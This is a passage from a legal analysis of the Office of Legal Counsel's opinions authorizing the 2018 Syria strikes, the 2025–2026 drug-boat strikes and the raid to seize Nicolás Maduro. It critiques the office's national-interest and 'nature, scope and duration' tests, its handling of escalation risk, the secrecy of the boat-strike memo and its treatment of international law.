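On April 7, 2018, the Syrian government attacked Douma, a suburb of Damascus, with chemical weapons, killing dozens of civilians. American intelligence agencies concluded that the government had used chlorine and perhaps sarin. Six days later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie said at a Department of Defense (2018) briefing the next morning that 76 missiles had hit the Barzeh Research and Development Center in greater Damascus, and the other 29 had hit a storage site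 and a bunker at Him Shinshar, near Homs. All of them landed within a minute or two of 4 a.m. local time, although the whole operation lasted several hours.

Engel wrote that the United States had launched all 105 missiles from ships. According to McKenzie's figures, American forces fired 85, including 19 from B-1 bombers, and the allies fired the rest. The mistake does not weaken the legal argument, since it overstates the American part in the strikes. But Engel was writing seven weeks after the strikes and cited McKenzie's briefing, which suggests that nobody checked the military facts very closely.

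In 2017 the United States struck Shayrat, the airfield from which Syrian aircraft had delivered the sarin. The 2018 strikes were meant to damage Syria's long-term ability to research, develop and use chemical weapons. One target, Barzeh, was a center for research, development, production and testing. OLC was therefore approving an attack on a research center, and this fact about the case matters most for a strike on an AI laboratory. McKenzie said destroying Barzeh did Syria far more harm than hitting an airfield, because the center's equipment could not be moved.

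### The list of accepted interests

Before turning to Syria, Engel listed the national interests that OLC had accepted as reasons for a president to use force. OLC's published opinions on Libya and the earlier interventions did not include as full a list.

| Interest | Main precedents Engel cited | Used for Syria in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Americans and their property | OLC's 1980 opinion; Haiti, 2004 | No |
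| Helping allies | Korea, 1950; Haiti, 1994 | No |
| Supporting the United Nations | Somalia, 1992; Haiti, 2004 | No |
| Regional stability | Bosnia, 1995; Haiti, 2004; Libya, 2011 | Yes |
| Limiting humanitarian disasters | Iraq, 2014 | Yes |
| Deterring the use and proliferation of chemical weapons | Trump's 2017 report on Shayrat | Yes |

Engel argued that Syria's chemical weapons threatened regional stability because they might reach terrorists or fragile governments, and because other rulers might copy their use. He added that the civil war had helped ISIS grow, given Russia and Iran an opening, and driven more than 5 million refugees into neighboring countries. For the humanitarian interest, he relied on the 2014 opinion about Iraq and noted that 13.1 million people in Syria needed aid. Iraq's government, however, had asked for help, while Syria's government was the target of the 2018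 strikes.

The strikes could do little about most of this. Assad's forces were also killing civilians with barrel bombs and other conventional weapons, as a reporter pointed out at the Department of Defense briefing. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Dana White, replied that the United States did not intend to get involved in the civil war. McKenzie said the missiles had targeted chemical weapons "to send a message". Engel described the harm done by the whole war but approved an operation aimed at a small part of it. OLC's test allows this because the president must reasonably believe that the action serves an important interest, but the action need not achieve much.

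Engel wrote that his aim was to set out the president's reasons and relate them to the precedents. He did not aim to weigh the worth of the interests, which he called "a question more of policy than of law". He added that he would not expect any president to use force without a substantial basis for thinking it necessary.

Bradley and Goldsmith see this as a concession that the first part of the test is empty. They point out that OLC has no criteria for which interests qualify, how many a president needs or how strong they must be. Once OLC accepts an interest in one opinion, it can cite that interest in the next, and regional stability will be at stake almost any time a president wants to use force. They conclude that OLC really asks only whether the operation is a war. OLC may be right to leave judgments about interests to the president, but if the importance of an interest is a matter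 of policy, it is hard to see why its presence should settle how power is divided between the president and Congress.

### Chemical weapons as a reason to use force

Engel admitted he was "unaware of prior Presidents justifying U.S. military actions based on this interest" under domestic law. But he argued that it was consistent with the interests presidents had relied on before, and spent several pages showing how long the United States had opposed chemical weapons.

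Engel first cited two treaties as evidence. A 1925 protocol bans the use of poison gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, also bans developing, producing and keeping chemical weapons. He noted that presidents had repeatedly declared or renewed a national emergency over the proliferation of chemical weapons since 1990, and that Congress cited Iraq's chemical weapons as one reason for authorizing war in 2002. He also cited four resolutions on Syria, adopted between 2013 and 2016, in which the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons or called it a threat to international peace.

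This record shows that the interest is important, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is much weaker evidence that a president may act on it alone. The treaties do not provide for military force against a country that breaks them, as Balkinization notes. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The 2002 example even suggests the opposite, since Congress voted that time.

The facts in Syria gave Engel better support. By the government's count, Assad's forces had used chemical weapons more than fifteen times since June 2017 in the suburb of East Ghouta alone. ISIS had used them too, and Russia had recently used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain. Engel adopted the government's warning that Syria's attacks could "desensitize the world" and make other states more likely to acquire such weapons. He acknowledged that the 2017 strike had not stopped Assad and took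 this as a sign that the danger persisted, though it could also be a sign that such strikes don't deter chemical attacks.

The Security Council had authorized force in Libya, and Caroline Krass counted the Council's credibility among the interests at stake there. The Council had not authorized force in Syria, where Russia could veto any resolution, so Engel could not claim to be upholding a decision to use force. He cited the Council's resolutions only to show that the world condemned chemical weapons, and he treated deterring their use as an American interest in its own right. Obama had also been prepared to act without the Council in 2013, when he said he was "comfortable going forward without" its approval (New Statesman 2013).

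Engel's argument is less new if we count the secret advice that Obama's lawyers gave him. Goldsmith (2018), in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria Brings Obama Legal Rationales Out*, writes that Engel's opinion follows "straightforwardly" from Obama-era reasoning. The 2014 Iraq opinion had already accepted the humanitarian interest. Obama's lawyers had also advised him, in their memo on a "hypothetical case", that he could cite an interest in "trying to impede the use or proliferation of chemical weapons". Goldsmith called the opinion's view of presidential power extraordinarily broad, but wrote that it should surprise nobody because it had been obvious under Obama.

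Balkinization considers the chemical weapons interest the most striking part of the opinion because Engel didn't need it. Regional stability and humanitarian concerns would have been enough under the earlier precedents. Obama's lawyers had raised this interest earlier, but in private advice that he did not act on. Engel made it part of OLC's published precedents after Trump had relied on it to bomb Syria twice.

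The most important dispute is whether the same reasoning would justify strikes on weapons that nobody has used. Balkinization suggests reading the passage with "nuclear" in place of "chemical" and asking whether it would justify a strike on Iran or North Korea. Engel had relied on deterring the proliferation of chemical weapons as well as their use, and the emergency declaration he cited covers all weapons of mass destruction. Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor who had worked at OLC under Obama, raised this concern in 2013. In a passage that he republished in Just Security's *Why the strikes against Syria probably violate the U.N. Charter*, he called the chemical weapons norm an interest "of the first order" but an unprecedented basis for a president to act alone. He warned that accepting it would open "a whole new category" of uses of force, with strikes on Iran's nuclear capabilities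 as the obvious example. Senator Tim Kaine raised the same concern days before the 2018 attack, telling The Daily Beast that he wondered what would then stop Trump from bombing North Korea or Iran.

A cautious lawyer could read the precedent more narrowly, as covering only weapons that a government has already used and that a treaty bans. Engel concluded that "in such circumstances" the president could strike facilities "that support the regime's use of chemical weapons", and those circumstances included years of attacks, one of them just a week earlier. But Engel did not write those limits into his reasoning, and he did not say whether deterrence would have been enough without the other two interests. A later lawyer who wanted to approve a preventive strike could quote the words "and proliferation" and omit the circumstances.

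### Why OLC did not call it a war

On the second part of the test, Engel gave three reasons why the attack did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. First, the plan used no ground troops, and "no U.S. airplanes crossed into Syrian airspace". Second, the mission was limited to three targets, all tied to chemical weapons, and did not aim to take territory or change the government. Third, the attack would be over in hours. He wrote that the plan "fell far short" of the troop deployments to Haiti and Bosnia and of the Libya operation, where more than 600 missiles and precision-guided bombs had fallen in the opening phase.

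Engel's claim about airspace is doubtful. *Syria Strike Story Shifting; AFCENT Says F-22s Flew Strike Cap*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that F-22 fighters protected American ground forces "during and after" the strikes, and reports his statement that only the F-22 was suited to operating inside Syria's air defenses. A notice from the F-22s' home base, Joint Base Langley-Eustis, titled *JBLE Airmen return from frontline* (2018), describes them flying "deep into Syrian territory" as the coalition attacked. Engel may have meant only the aircraft that launched missiles, and American planes were already flying over eastern Syria regularly because of the war on ISIS. Even so, Americans in the air and on the ground were within reach of Syrian forces that night, and Engel had cited the absence of Americans to show that the operation put few of them at risk.

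The campaign's expected duration was also unclear. Trump had said that it could be "sustained", while Defense Secretary James Mattis said that "right now" it was a "one-time shot" and did not rule out more attacks, according to PBS NewsHour's *Defense Secretary Mattis says strikes against Syria are a 'one-time shot'* (2018). Engel quoted Mattis, but Trump promised "additional action, as necessary and appropriate" in his report to Congress, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. No further strikes on the chemical weapons program followed that spring, and the fighting ended too soon to test the 60-day clock. But Engel did not explain how OLC would treat a series of such attacks. If it measured each one separately, a president could bomb a country every few months without ever reaching the scale of a war.

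In the Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Kaine Statement On Release Of DOJ Opinion On April 2018 Syria Airstrikes*, Kaine called OLC's reasoning "nonsense" and asked whether anyone doubted that Americans would call it an act of war if a foreign country fired missiles at the United States. He had voted for military action against Assad in 2013, and he objected to the 2017 strike because Trump had not asked Congress. OLC would answer that an act can be warlike but still too small to need a vote in Congress, since its standard measures how heavily the United States is committing itself. That addresses Kaine's point about what counts as an act of war, but not his deeper point that an attack on another country can start a war even if the attacker commits little to it.

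Engel looked to *Bas v. Tingy* (1800) for early support for the idea that a war can be too small to need Congress's approval. In that case the Supreme Court distinguished full war between nations from an "imperfect war", limited in its places and targets. But the case arose from a naval conflict with France that Congress had authorized by statute in 1798. Engel conceded this in a footnote and said he was citing the decision only for the distinction. The distinction alone doesn't show that a president can wage a limited war without Congress.

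Engel also retold the story of Jefferson and Tripoli, which opponents of presidential war-making like to cite because Jefferson turned to Congress. According to the history Engel used, Jefferson had already ordered the navy to sink, burn or destroy hostile ships if the Barbary powers declared war. After Tripoli declared war, an American vessel made a surprise attack, and Jefferson's report to Congress omitted that the attack was offensive. This does make Jefferson look less scrupulous, but it is also a problem for OLC's theory, which depends on Congress having accepted what presidents did, because Congress can't have accepted something that Jefferson kept from it.

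Engel listed Truman's decision to fight in Korea among his precedents, without the reservations that earlier OLC lawyers had attached to it. Lederman saw a similar problem here. He told the *New York Times*, in the article that WRAL carried, that this was in "tension" with the rest of the opinion. If large and prolonged wars need Congress's approval, Truman exceeded his power in Korea, and his decision is not a valid precedent.

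### The risk of escalation

The opinion is most careful in assessing the risk of escalation. Engel wrote that OLC had looked beyond "the contours of the first strike" and considered whether the attack could grow into a wider conflict with Syria or its allies, Russia and Iran. He took the principle from a 1994 letter on Haiti in which Walter Dellinger had weighed the risk of serious resistance. Lederman, otherwise a critic, praised Engel for stressing this principle.

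OLC asked how likely escalation was and what the military was doing to prevent it. Officials told the office that escalation was unlikely, and its lawyers reviewed materials supporting that judgment. Engel listed the precautions. Planners chose targets closely tied to chemical weapons so that Assad would not mistake the attack for an attempt to overthrow him. They picked sites where few civilians would be hurt and struck at 4 a.m., which in Engel's view made Syrian retaliation less likely. They avoided places where Russian soldiers might be and used an existing military channel to keep American and Russian aircraft apart.

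That channel could prevent an accident, but it could not stop Russia from deciding to respond. McKenzie told reporters that the United States had made "no agreements with the Russians" beforehand and had shared only limited information. The American military had prepared for a response, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-22s over Syria were ready to strike Syrian or Russian air defenses if they threatened coalition aircraft or American troops. Syria fired about 40 missiles into the air, most of them after the last coalition missile had hit. Russia switched on its air defenses but did not use them.

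Events therefore bore out the advice, but they don't show how much risk OLC would have tolerated. Engel wrote that "some risk of escalation" does not turn an operation into a war, but he gave no threshold above which it would. He also didn't consider whether a small chance of fighting Russia, which has nuclear weapons, should count for more than a larger chance of skirmishes with Syria. Bradley and Goldsmith write that the Syrian operation was far smaller than the one in Libya but arguably more dangerous, because American troops and Russian forces were both in Syria. Under OLC's approach, lawyers can easily measure the size of a strike, but they rely on the officials planning it for a forecast of the danger.

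### What Engel left out

Some of Trump's defenders had claimed in April that the 2001 AUMF or the War Powers Resolution authorized the strikes. Engel adopted neither argument, writing that the campaign against ISIS stood on "a different legal footing" and repeating that the War Powers Resolution is not a source of authority. Goldsmith observed that Engel also did not rely on the much broader theories of presidential power that OLC had adopted under George W. Bush and never withdrawn.

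Engel did not discuss the UN Charter, and Lederman sees this omission as a problem under American constitutional law. The Charter forbids force against another state without Security Council approval or a claim of self-defense, and the United States has ratified it. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land and requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but in Lederman's view a president acting alone cannot. Because he accepts OLC's two-part test in outline, he also argued within its terms that breaking the Charter has such serious consequences that it should make an operation a war by its "nature", however short.

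OLC had rejected the premise in 1989, when it concluded that the Charter's ban on force is "not legally binding on the political branches" as domestic law, because the ban does not set a rule for courts to apply. Lederman rightly calls that a non sequitur, since a rule can bind a president even if no judge will enforce it. Engel did not have to defend the 1989 position, because he had confined his opinion to whether Trump needed Congress's approval.

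## Boat strikes and the seizure of Maduro, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, T. Elliot Gaiser, who had taken over OLC that August, approved sending American troops into Venezuela to seize its president, Nicolás Maduro. He relied heavily on OLC's 1989 view of the UN Charter, which Steven Engel had not needed when he approved the Syria strikes. By that December, American forces had been killing people aboard suspected drug boats for more than three months under another OLC opinion, which the administration has kept secret. At the start of the Venezuela opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), Gaiser wrote that he was adopting his office's earlier advice on the cartels rather than repeating it, so part of the reasoning behind the released opinion is in documents the public cannot read.

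### An armed conflict with drug cartels

President Trump announced the first boat strike on September 2, 2025, and said it had targeted members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He had already issued a classified directive naming certain cartels as "designated terrorist organizations". The military has since attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. A strike on November 30, 2026, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). Inquisitr counts it as the 73rd that the government has disclosed (*US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat*, 2026). Another on December 5 killed two and brought the Associated Press's count of the dead to at least 248 (Williams, 2026, *U.S. Caribbean Boat Strike Kills Two as Toll Nears 250*). The administration has published little evidence about who the dead were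 or what they were carrying.

OLC wrote its opinion on the strikes in September 2025, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). In October, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to tell senators whether the opinion existed. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *OLC Drug Cartel Memo FOIA* recounts that Charles Young, Trump's nominee for Army general counsel, acknowledged it at another hearing the same day and said an interagency group of lawyers had produced it. According to press reports summarized in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), the opinion's main conclusions are that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so the strikes are lawful acts of war, and that the people who order or carry them out are immune from prosecution.

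Whether the United States is in an "armed conflict" is a question of international law, but here the answer also affects whether American personnel have committed murder under US law. OLC's precedents treat a soldier who kills in war as acting with public authority, which takes the killing outside the murder statutes. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, those precedents extend the exception only to killings that comply with the law of armed conflict. If no armed conflict exists, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and the government may not kill suspects who pose no immediate danger. OLC's promise of immunity, which Jack Goldsmith calls a golden shield, therefore depends heavily on the claim that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels.

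That claim is hard to support, because selling drugs is not the same as attacking the country, even though drugs kill many Americans. A state is in an armed conflict with a private group only if the group is organized and engaged in "protracted armed violence" against it. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes* argues that no cartel plausibly meets that test in relation to the United States.

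Part of the government's answer appears in the Venezuela opinion. Defending the boat strikes in passing, Gaiser wrote that the law of armed conflict allows the killing of civilians who take part in hostilities "by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Charlie Trumbull and Michael Schmitt, two specialists in that law, reject this in Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*. Helping to pay for a war is not the same as fighting in it, and the Pentagon's own manual distinguishes between them. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, reports their warning that Gaiser's rule would let an enemy kill American civilians who make weapons or supply bases. Gaiser cited nothing to support the rule, which also assumes that a war is already under way, because a smuggler's profits can sustain a cartel's war only if the cartel is fighting one.

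### Drones beyond the reach of the boats

Trump reported the first strike to Congress within two days under the War Powers Resolution, so the resolution's 60-day limit expired at the beginning of November 2025. Congress had not authorized the campaign, but the administration told lawmakers that the strikes could continue because they were not "hostilities" under the resolution. Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and the ships were too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

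Harold Koh relied on four factors when he defended the Libya campaign, and low risk to American forces was only one of them. The boat strikes are an American campaign with no allied command and no announced end, so the argument rests mostly on the distance between the drones and their targets. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked the reasoning in its headline as a claim that the less of a threat the people on the boats pose, the more justified the government is in murdering them. The hostilities argument concerns only the deadline, not whether the killing is legal, so the headline confuses two questions. But it describes the incentive correctly, because under this reading strikes on defenseless targets don't trigger the deadline.

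The administration can cite the 1975 letter in which executive branch lawyers defined hostilities as exchanges of fire. It can also argue that it did not concede hostilities by reporting the first strike, because some situations that require a report do not start the clock. But it is hard to see why it would report a missile strike on a boat unless American forces had entered hostilities.

The hostilities argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument for killing the crews. Gaiser justified the strikes by classing the smugglers as civilians "directly participating in hostilities". Yet the government argues that, for the purposes of the War Powers clock, the Americans firing at them are not in hostilities. Koh had taken a similar position on Libya, where he found an armed conflict but no hostilities, and a word can have different meanings in two bodies of law. But the contradiction is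 stronger here because the government's legal case for killing the smugglers depends on their taking part in hostilities.

OLC has not made public how it applied the two-part test to the boats. A later lawyer could easily conclude that the strikes did not need Congress's approval under Caroline Krass's general standard from 2011, which requires approval for prolonged and substantial fighting that puts American personnel at risk. Seventy-three strikes over fifteen months are prolonged, but they expose almost no Americans to danger. If only risk to Americans counts, more deaths from the strikes would not make it harder to satisfy either the test or the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock.

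### Secret advice that commanders follow

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the boat strike opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on October 15, 2025, and sued in December. By then the government had acknowledged more than 20 strikes and more than 80 deaths, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials had also confirmed that during one strike in early September, American forces attacked a second time to kill survivors of the first attack.

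The act lets agencies withhold legal advice they received while making a decision, but not their "working law", meaning rules they have adopted and apply to the public. In a May 2026 brief, the ACLU (2026) argued that the opinion could not have been part of deliberations because OLC wrote it after the decision to strike, and that the Pentagon had adopted it in any case. In July the two groups sent the judge new evidence from Todd Blanche's Senate confirmation hearing, which the ACLU (2026) said confirmed that the opinion governs the campaign.

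Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan accepted most of this on September 30, 2026, by which time the strikes had reportedly killed 234 people. In a 66-page ruling, he found that the Pentagon had "treated the Memo as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". He rejected the government's claims that internal deliberation and lawyer-client confidentiality justified secrecy, but left open a third claim based on the presidential communications privilege, which protects closely held advice to the president. He gave the government until October 14 to hand him the opinion for private review and to explain who had seen it and how they had used it.

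The third privilege depends partly on how widely the opinion has been shared. The Pentagon's general counsel attested that the opinion is kept in a secure room in his office, but Engelmayer wrote that this "raises more questions than answers". Quoting a phrase from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the judge noted that a commander could "rigorously follow" the opinion without having read it if someone had passed on its conclusions. Engelmayer also wrote that needing to know the limits of his authority does not make a commander an adviser to the president.

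A golden shield protects people who rely on it, so everyone from the planners to the drone crews has to know what OLC decided. But the more widely officials share those conclusions, the harder it becomes to describe the opinion as advice meant for the president.

On October 8 the Justice Department asked Engelmayer to reconsider his order and let it keep the list of readers secret (Kalmbacher 2026, *'Misapprehension of the law'*). On November 20 the ACLU responded to further government filings, arguing that those filings confirmed the privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). The government had not released the opinion by then. The opinion is also missing from the list of new opinions on the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, a list that runs to November 5, 2026.

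### An arrest as a reason to use force

The administration was much quicker to release its opinion on Venezuela. On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in the country while Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. More than 150 military aircraft took part, and the raid ended within hours. Ten days later the Justice Department published a heavily redacted copy of Gaiser's opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel placed it in an electronic reading room for documents that are not among its formally published opinions and may not reflect its current views. Later lawyers may find the opinion easier to disown as a result, but they can still cite it.

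The National Security Council's legal adviser asked whether the president could order troops to help law enforcement remove Maduro by force and bring him to the United States for trial. Gaiser first answered orally, then signed the written opinion on December 23, one day after officials briefed his office on the facts. In it, he treated the raid as support for an arrest.

The statutes he considered cover the transport of terrorism suspects, but prosecutors had not charged Maduro with the crimes those statutes describe. He also found "no established, independent test" for using the military to support law enforcement abroad on Article II authority alone. He relied instead on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, who then ran OLC and later became attorney general.

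Barr had concluded that FBI agents could arrest a fugitive in another country without that country's permission if the president or attorney general approved. He reasoned that the president has inherent power to enforce federal law, which includes arresting fugitives abroad. He also argued that the president keeps this power even if the statutes on the FBI's authority allow only arrests that comply with international law. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) quotes Gaiser repeating this last argument. Barr's opinion was also the source of OLC's position that the UN Charter's ban on force does not bind the president as domestic law.

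Barr's opinion is about agents making an arrest. Maurer, a critic of the Venezuela opinion, points out that Gaiser never explained why Barr's reasoning should extend to special forces, a naval force and fleets of military aircraft. To show that troops may take part, Gaiser cited another 1989 OLC opinion, which held that the Posse Comitatus Act, a law restricting the use of the military as police, does not apply overseas. Even if both opinions are right, they establish only that American officials may seize a fugitive abroad and that soldiers may help, not how much fighting a president may start to do so. Gaiser used the two-part test to address that question.

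On the first part, the national interest, Gaiser cited the seriousness of Maduro's alleged crimes, the need to protect civilians and the likelihood that Maduro would resist arrest. He also said agents would fail without military help. Officials had told OLC to assume that up to 200 armed guards, sent and equipped by another country, were protecting Maduro in what Gaiser called "a literal fort". Gaiser concluded that this level of resistance "supports the need for military forces", according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026).

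Under this reasoning, the better defended a fugitive is, the more force the government can justify using to arrest him. Agents need soldiers to deal with the guards, the soldiers need aircraft to reach the fort, and someone has to bomb the air defenses along the way so the aircraft can get through. Gaiser did require the force to be proportional to the task of supporting an arrest, which rules out gratuitous destruction but does little to limit force when the target lives on a military base in a capital city.

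Gaiser acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Intelligence agencies had "difficulty corroborating" reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking. Gaiser wrote that Maduro could be called the de facto leader of the Cartel de los Soles, an alleged network of corrupt Venezuelan officers, but neither of the two Drug Enforcement Administration reports he cited lists Maduro among its important members, and one names someone else as leader. OLC had seen no intelligence that weapons in Venezuela would soon be used against the United States. Maduro had sent aircraft to buzz American warships, but only after the Navy moved into the area, and commanders had not described this as a direct or imminent threat. Gaiser therefore wrote that OLC did not think the threat was enough to justify an attack on Venezuela itself.

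Given that concession, OLC had to rely heavily on the law enforcement argument. It concluded that the need to arrest Maduro justified an operation that included bombing Venezuela, even though by its own account the danger from Venezuela did not justify an attack.

Gaiser also appealed to regional stability, an interest OLC had accepted in earlier opinions. Just Security reads him as arguing that a failed arrest could destabilize the region, and that this risk was a reason to send enough troops to make the arrest succeed. He cited Engel's 2018 Syria opinion in support, but Engel was describing instability that Syria's government was causing, while the instability in Gaiser's example would have come from the American operation.

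### Facts that had counted toward war

The second part of the test was harder to satisfy. Gaiser acknowledged that the plan involved "the type of forces most likely to require congressional approval: boots on the ground", but wrote that this was "not dispositive". That is consistent with the precedents, since OLC had approved ground deployments to Haiti and Bosnia. But the troops sent there expected little resistance, whereas those sent to Venezuela had to seize a president from his bodyguards.

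The plan also called for bombing before the troops arrived. Gaiser compared the plan's scale with that of the Libya campaign and found that it "falls well-short". Just Security calls this cherry-picking. OLC had approved the use of troops in Haiti partly because there was no bombardment, and the bombardment of Libya partly because there were no troops, but the Venezuela plan included both. Gaiser's best answer is that OLC has always judged an operation as a whole, so limited bombing and a limited use of troops might together still amount to less than the months of bombing in Libya.

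The risk of American casualties was another difficulty. The route to Fort Tiuna, the base where Maduro was staying, might have had as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites, and OLC expected "heavy resistance on the approach". Intelligence agencies doubted the Venezuelan army's loyalty to Maduro, but nobody had suggested that the forces inside the fort would do anything "other than go down fighting", according to the excerpts published by TWZ, a defense news site.

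Gaiser responded that even "the full loss of the strike force" would probably not amount to the sustained casualties of a constitutional war. For comparison, he cited 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. That number counts only those killed in action, and the full American death toll was above 58,000. Either figure is a poor benchmark, because Vietnam was the war that led Congress to pass the War Powers Resolution, and almost any operation looks small beside it. The deaths of a few dozen Americans in Somalia in 1993 turned Congress against that mission. Dellinger had treated a low risk of casualties as one reason for finding that there was no war in Haiti, whereas Gaiser's approach would allow a high risk as long as the losses came all at once.

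Gaiser also accepted that regime change was an "inevitable" result of the raid. Krass and Engel had each noted that the president was not using force to overthrow a government. This mattered because that aim tends to draw a country into a long commitment. Gaiser again cited Haiti, but the Security Council had approved that mission and Haiti's elected president had asked for it.

### The missing contingency plan

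Gaiser called the risk that the raid would "lead to war" the most difficult part of his analysis. He considered whether heavy American losses might push the president to respond with more force, and whether Maduro's removal might cause civil unrest that American troops would have to deal with. OLC's lawyers asked about both scenarios, and officials "assured" them that there was no contingency plan for either. Gaiser treated this as a reason not to count the risk against the operation.

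In 2018 Engel had reasoned nearly the opposite way about the strikes on Syria, counting the military's precautions against escalation as a point in the strikes' favor. Congress had also required Clinton to find that an exit strategy existed before he sent troops to Haiti. Just Security concludes that Gaiser's approach rewards officials for not planning, since a written plan for a wider war would be evidence that such a war was foreseeable.

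On a more charitable reading, OLC judges the operation that a president has proposed, and if he had no plan to occupy Venezuela or fight on after a disaster, those were not part of the proposal. Any larger war would need a new decision, and perhaps a vote in Congress. WTOP reports that the lawyers also judged all-out war unlikely, so their conclusion did not depend only on the absence of a plan. The military had also prepared for some kinds of resistance. According to TWZ, American forces were ready to destroy three Venezuelan airfields if fighter jets tried to take off during the raid.

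This reading works badly when troops are on the ground. OLC has said it worries, and Gaiser repeated, that once ground forces are in trouble, Congress no longer has a real choice about whether to continue. If a helicopter full of soldiers had gone down in Caracas, the president would have had to decide within minutes whether to send more, and the lack of a plan for a wider fight would not have made one less likely.

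### A conclusion left to the president

Gaiser wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war, but he never stated that conclusion as his own. He also wrote that, on the facts presented to OLC, Trump "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the raid, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

Krass and Engel had used firmer language. Krass held that the Libya operation was not a war in the constitutional sense. The summary of Engel's 2018 opinion for the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) begins "The President could lawfully", and Engel wrote that the Syria strikes "fell far short" of earlier operations. Both lawyers deferred to the president on the national interest, asking only whether his judgment was reasonable, but OLC had decided for itself whether the operation was a war.

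Gaiser also deferred to the president on whether the operation was a war. If a president needs only to reasonably believe that an operation is in the national interest and is not a war, OLC can stop him only by finding one of those beliefs unreasonable. The word "likely" weakens the finding further. Gaiser had one day to assess the case after the final briefing, and he may have hedged because he thought it was close. A hedged opinion may also serve a president better than false confidence. But the people who rely on OLC need to know whether an order is lawful, and Gaiser told them only that the president could probably decide that it was.

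In his opening paragraphs, Gaiser writes that the president "could reasonably conclude" that the force "does not rise to the level of war in a constitutional sense". Pompilio's short summary of the opinion quotes the second phrase without the first. A future OLC lawyer looking for a precedent could drop the qualification in the same way.

Maurer objects to Gaiser's method. After writing that the Constitution defines the president's authority to order the raid, Gaiser cited the opinions on Libya and Syria without quoting the Constitution or discussing a case interpreting its division of war powers. Maurer applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true, to lawyers who repeat their office's earlier conclusions without asking whether those were right. He accepts that much of the opinion does not fit this description and credits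 Gaiser with disclosing several facts that weigh against Gaiser's own conclusion.

One of Gaiser's arguments from practice conflicts with the War Powers Resolution. He wrote that when Congress keeps funding agencies known to engage in a practice, the funding should count "as (at minimum) acquiescence". That may be a fair inference about agents who bring fugitives home for trial, but Section 8 of the resolution forbids it for sending troops into hostilities.

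### International law, used and set aside

Gaiser acknowledged that the raid would be a use of force against another country without its government's consent, and he wrote that it "will constitute an armed conflict under international law". He did not claim self-defense or offer any other justification under the UN Charter, and he wrote that OLC had "not reached a definitive conclusion" about how international law applied. He thought OLC did not need to decide the question because he held, following Barr, that international law does not limit the president's domestic legal authority to order the seizure of a fugitive abroad.

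Just Security repeats Martin Lederman's earlier objection over Syria that a treaty can bind a president even if no court will enforce it. *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that the administration could have made a case under international law and did more damage by not trying. One possible argument was that Venezuela's legitimate government, rather than Maduro's, had consented to the raid. Gaiser cited a textbook passage on valid consent that might have supported this claim, but he did not develop it, and Maduro was in control of the country.

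Gaiser did insist that the troops obey the law of armed conflict. OLC's exception from the murder statutes requires them to obey it, so dismissing it would have exposed American soldiers to prosecution. He set aside the parts of international law that might have prevented the president from ordering the raid.

### The case for the raid

Supporters of the opinion can point first to how short the operation was. American forces took one man and his wife, left within hours and held no territory. Under OLC's test, nature, scope and duration count together, and on duration the operation compares well with the seven-month war in Libya and the Bosnia deployment, which Clinton expected to last a year. Executive Functions notes that administrations of both parties have expanded the precedents for using force, which gave Gaiser many to cite.

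The law enforcement purpose also gives the operation a natural end, because an arrest is over once the defendant is in custody, while a campaign to protect civilians or deter chemical attacks can go on indefinitely. A White House official told CNN that the raid was lawful because it brought a longtime fugitive to the United States "to answer for his lifetime of crimes" (KION, 2026). The raid has a rough precedent in Panama. In December 1989, six months after Barr's opinion, President George H. W. Bush invaded the country with more than 20,000 troops and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida to face drug charges.

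Panama is a weaker precedent than it seems, because Bush also said he was protecting Americans there, after Panamanian soldiers had killed a US Marine. Gaiser conceded that law enforcement alone had never before been the constitutional basis for seizing a foreign leader by force. The aim of an arrest is also limited only in a formal sense when the person arrested runs a country. Gaiser himself expected the government to change, and an arrest warrant doesn't control what happens to the country after that.

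Relying on law enforcement also shifts power within the American government. Federal prosecutors, who work for the president, seek an indictment from a grand jury in secret, and Congress has no part in it. If an indictment can supply the interest that justifies a raid, the executive branch can create its own reason for using force. The argument works only when troops intend to capture alive a person charged in an American court, so it cannot justify the boat strikes, in which the United States killed people it had not charged.

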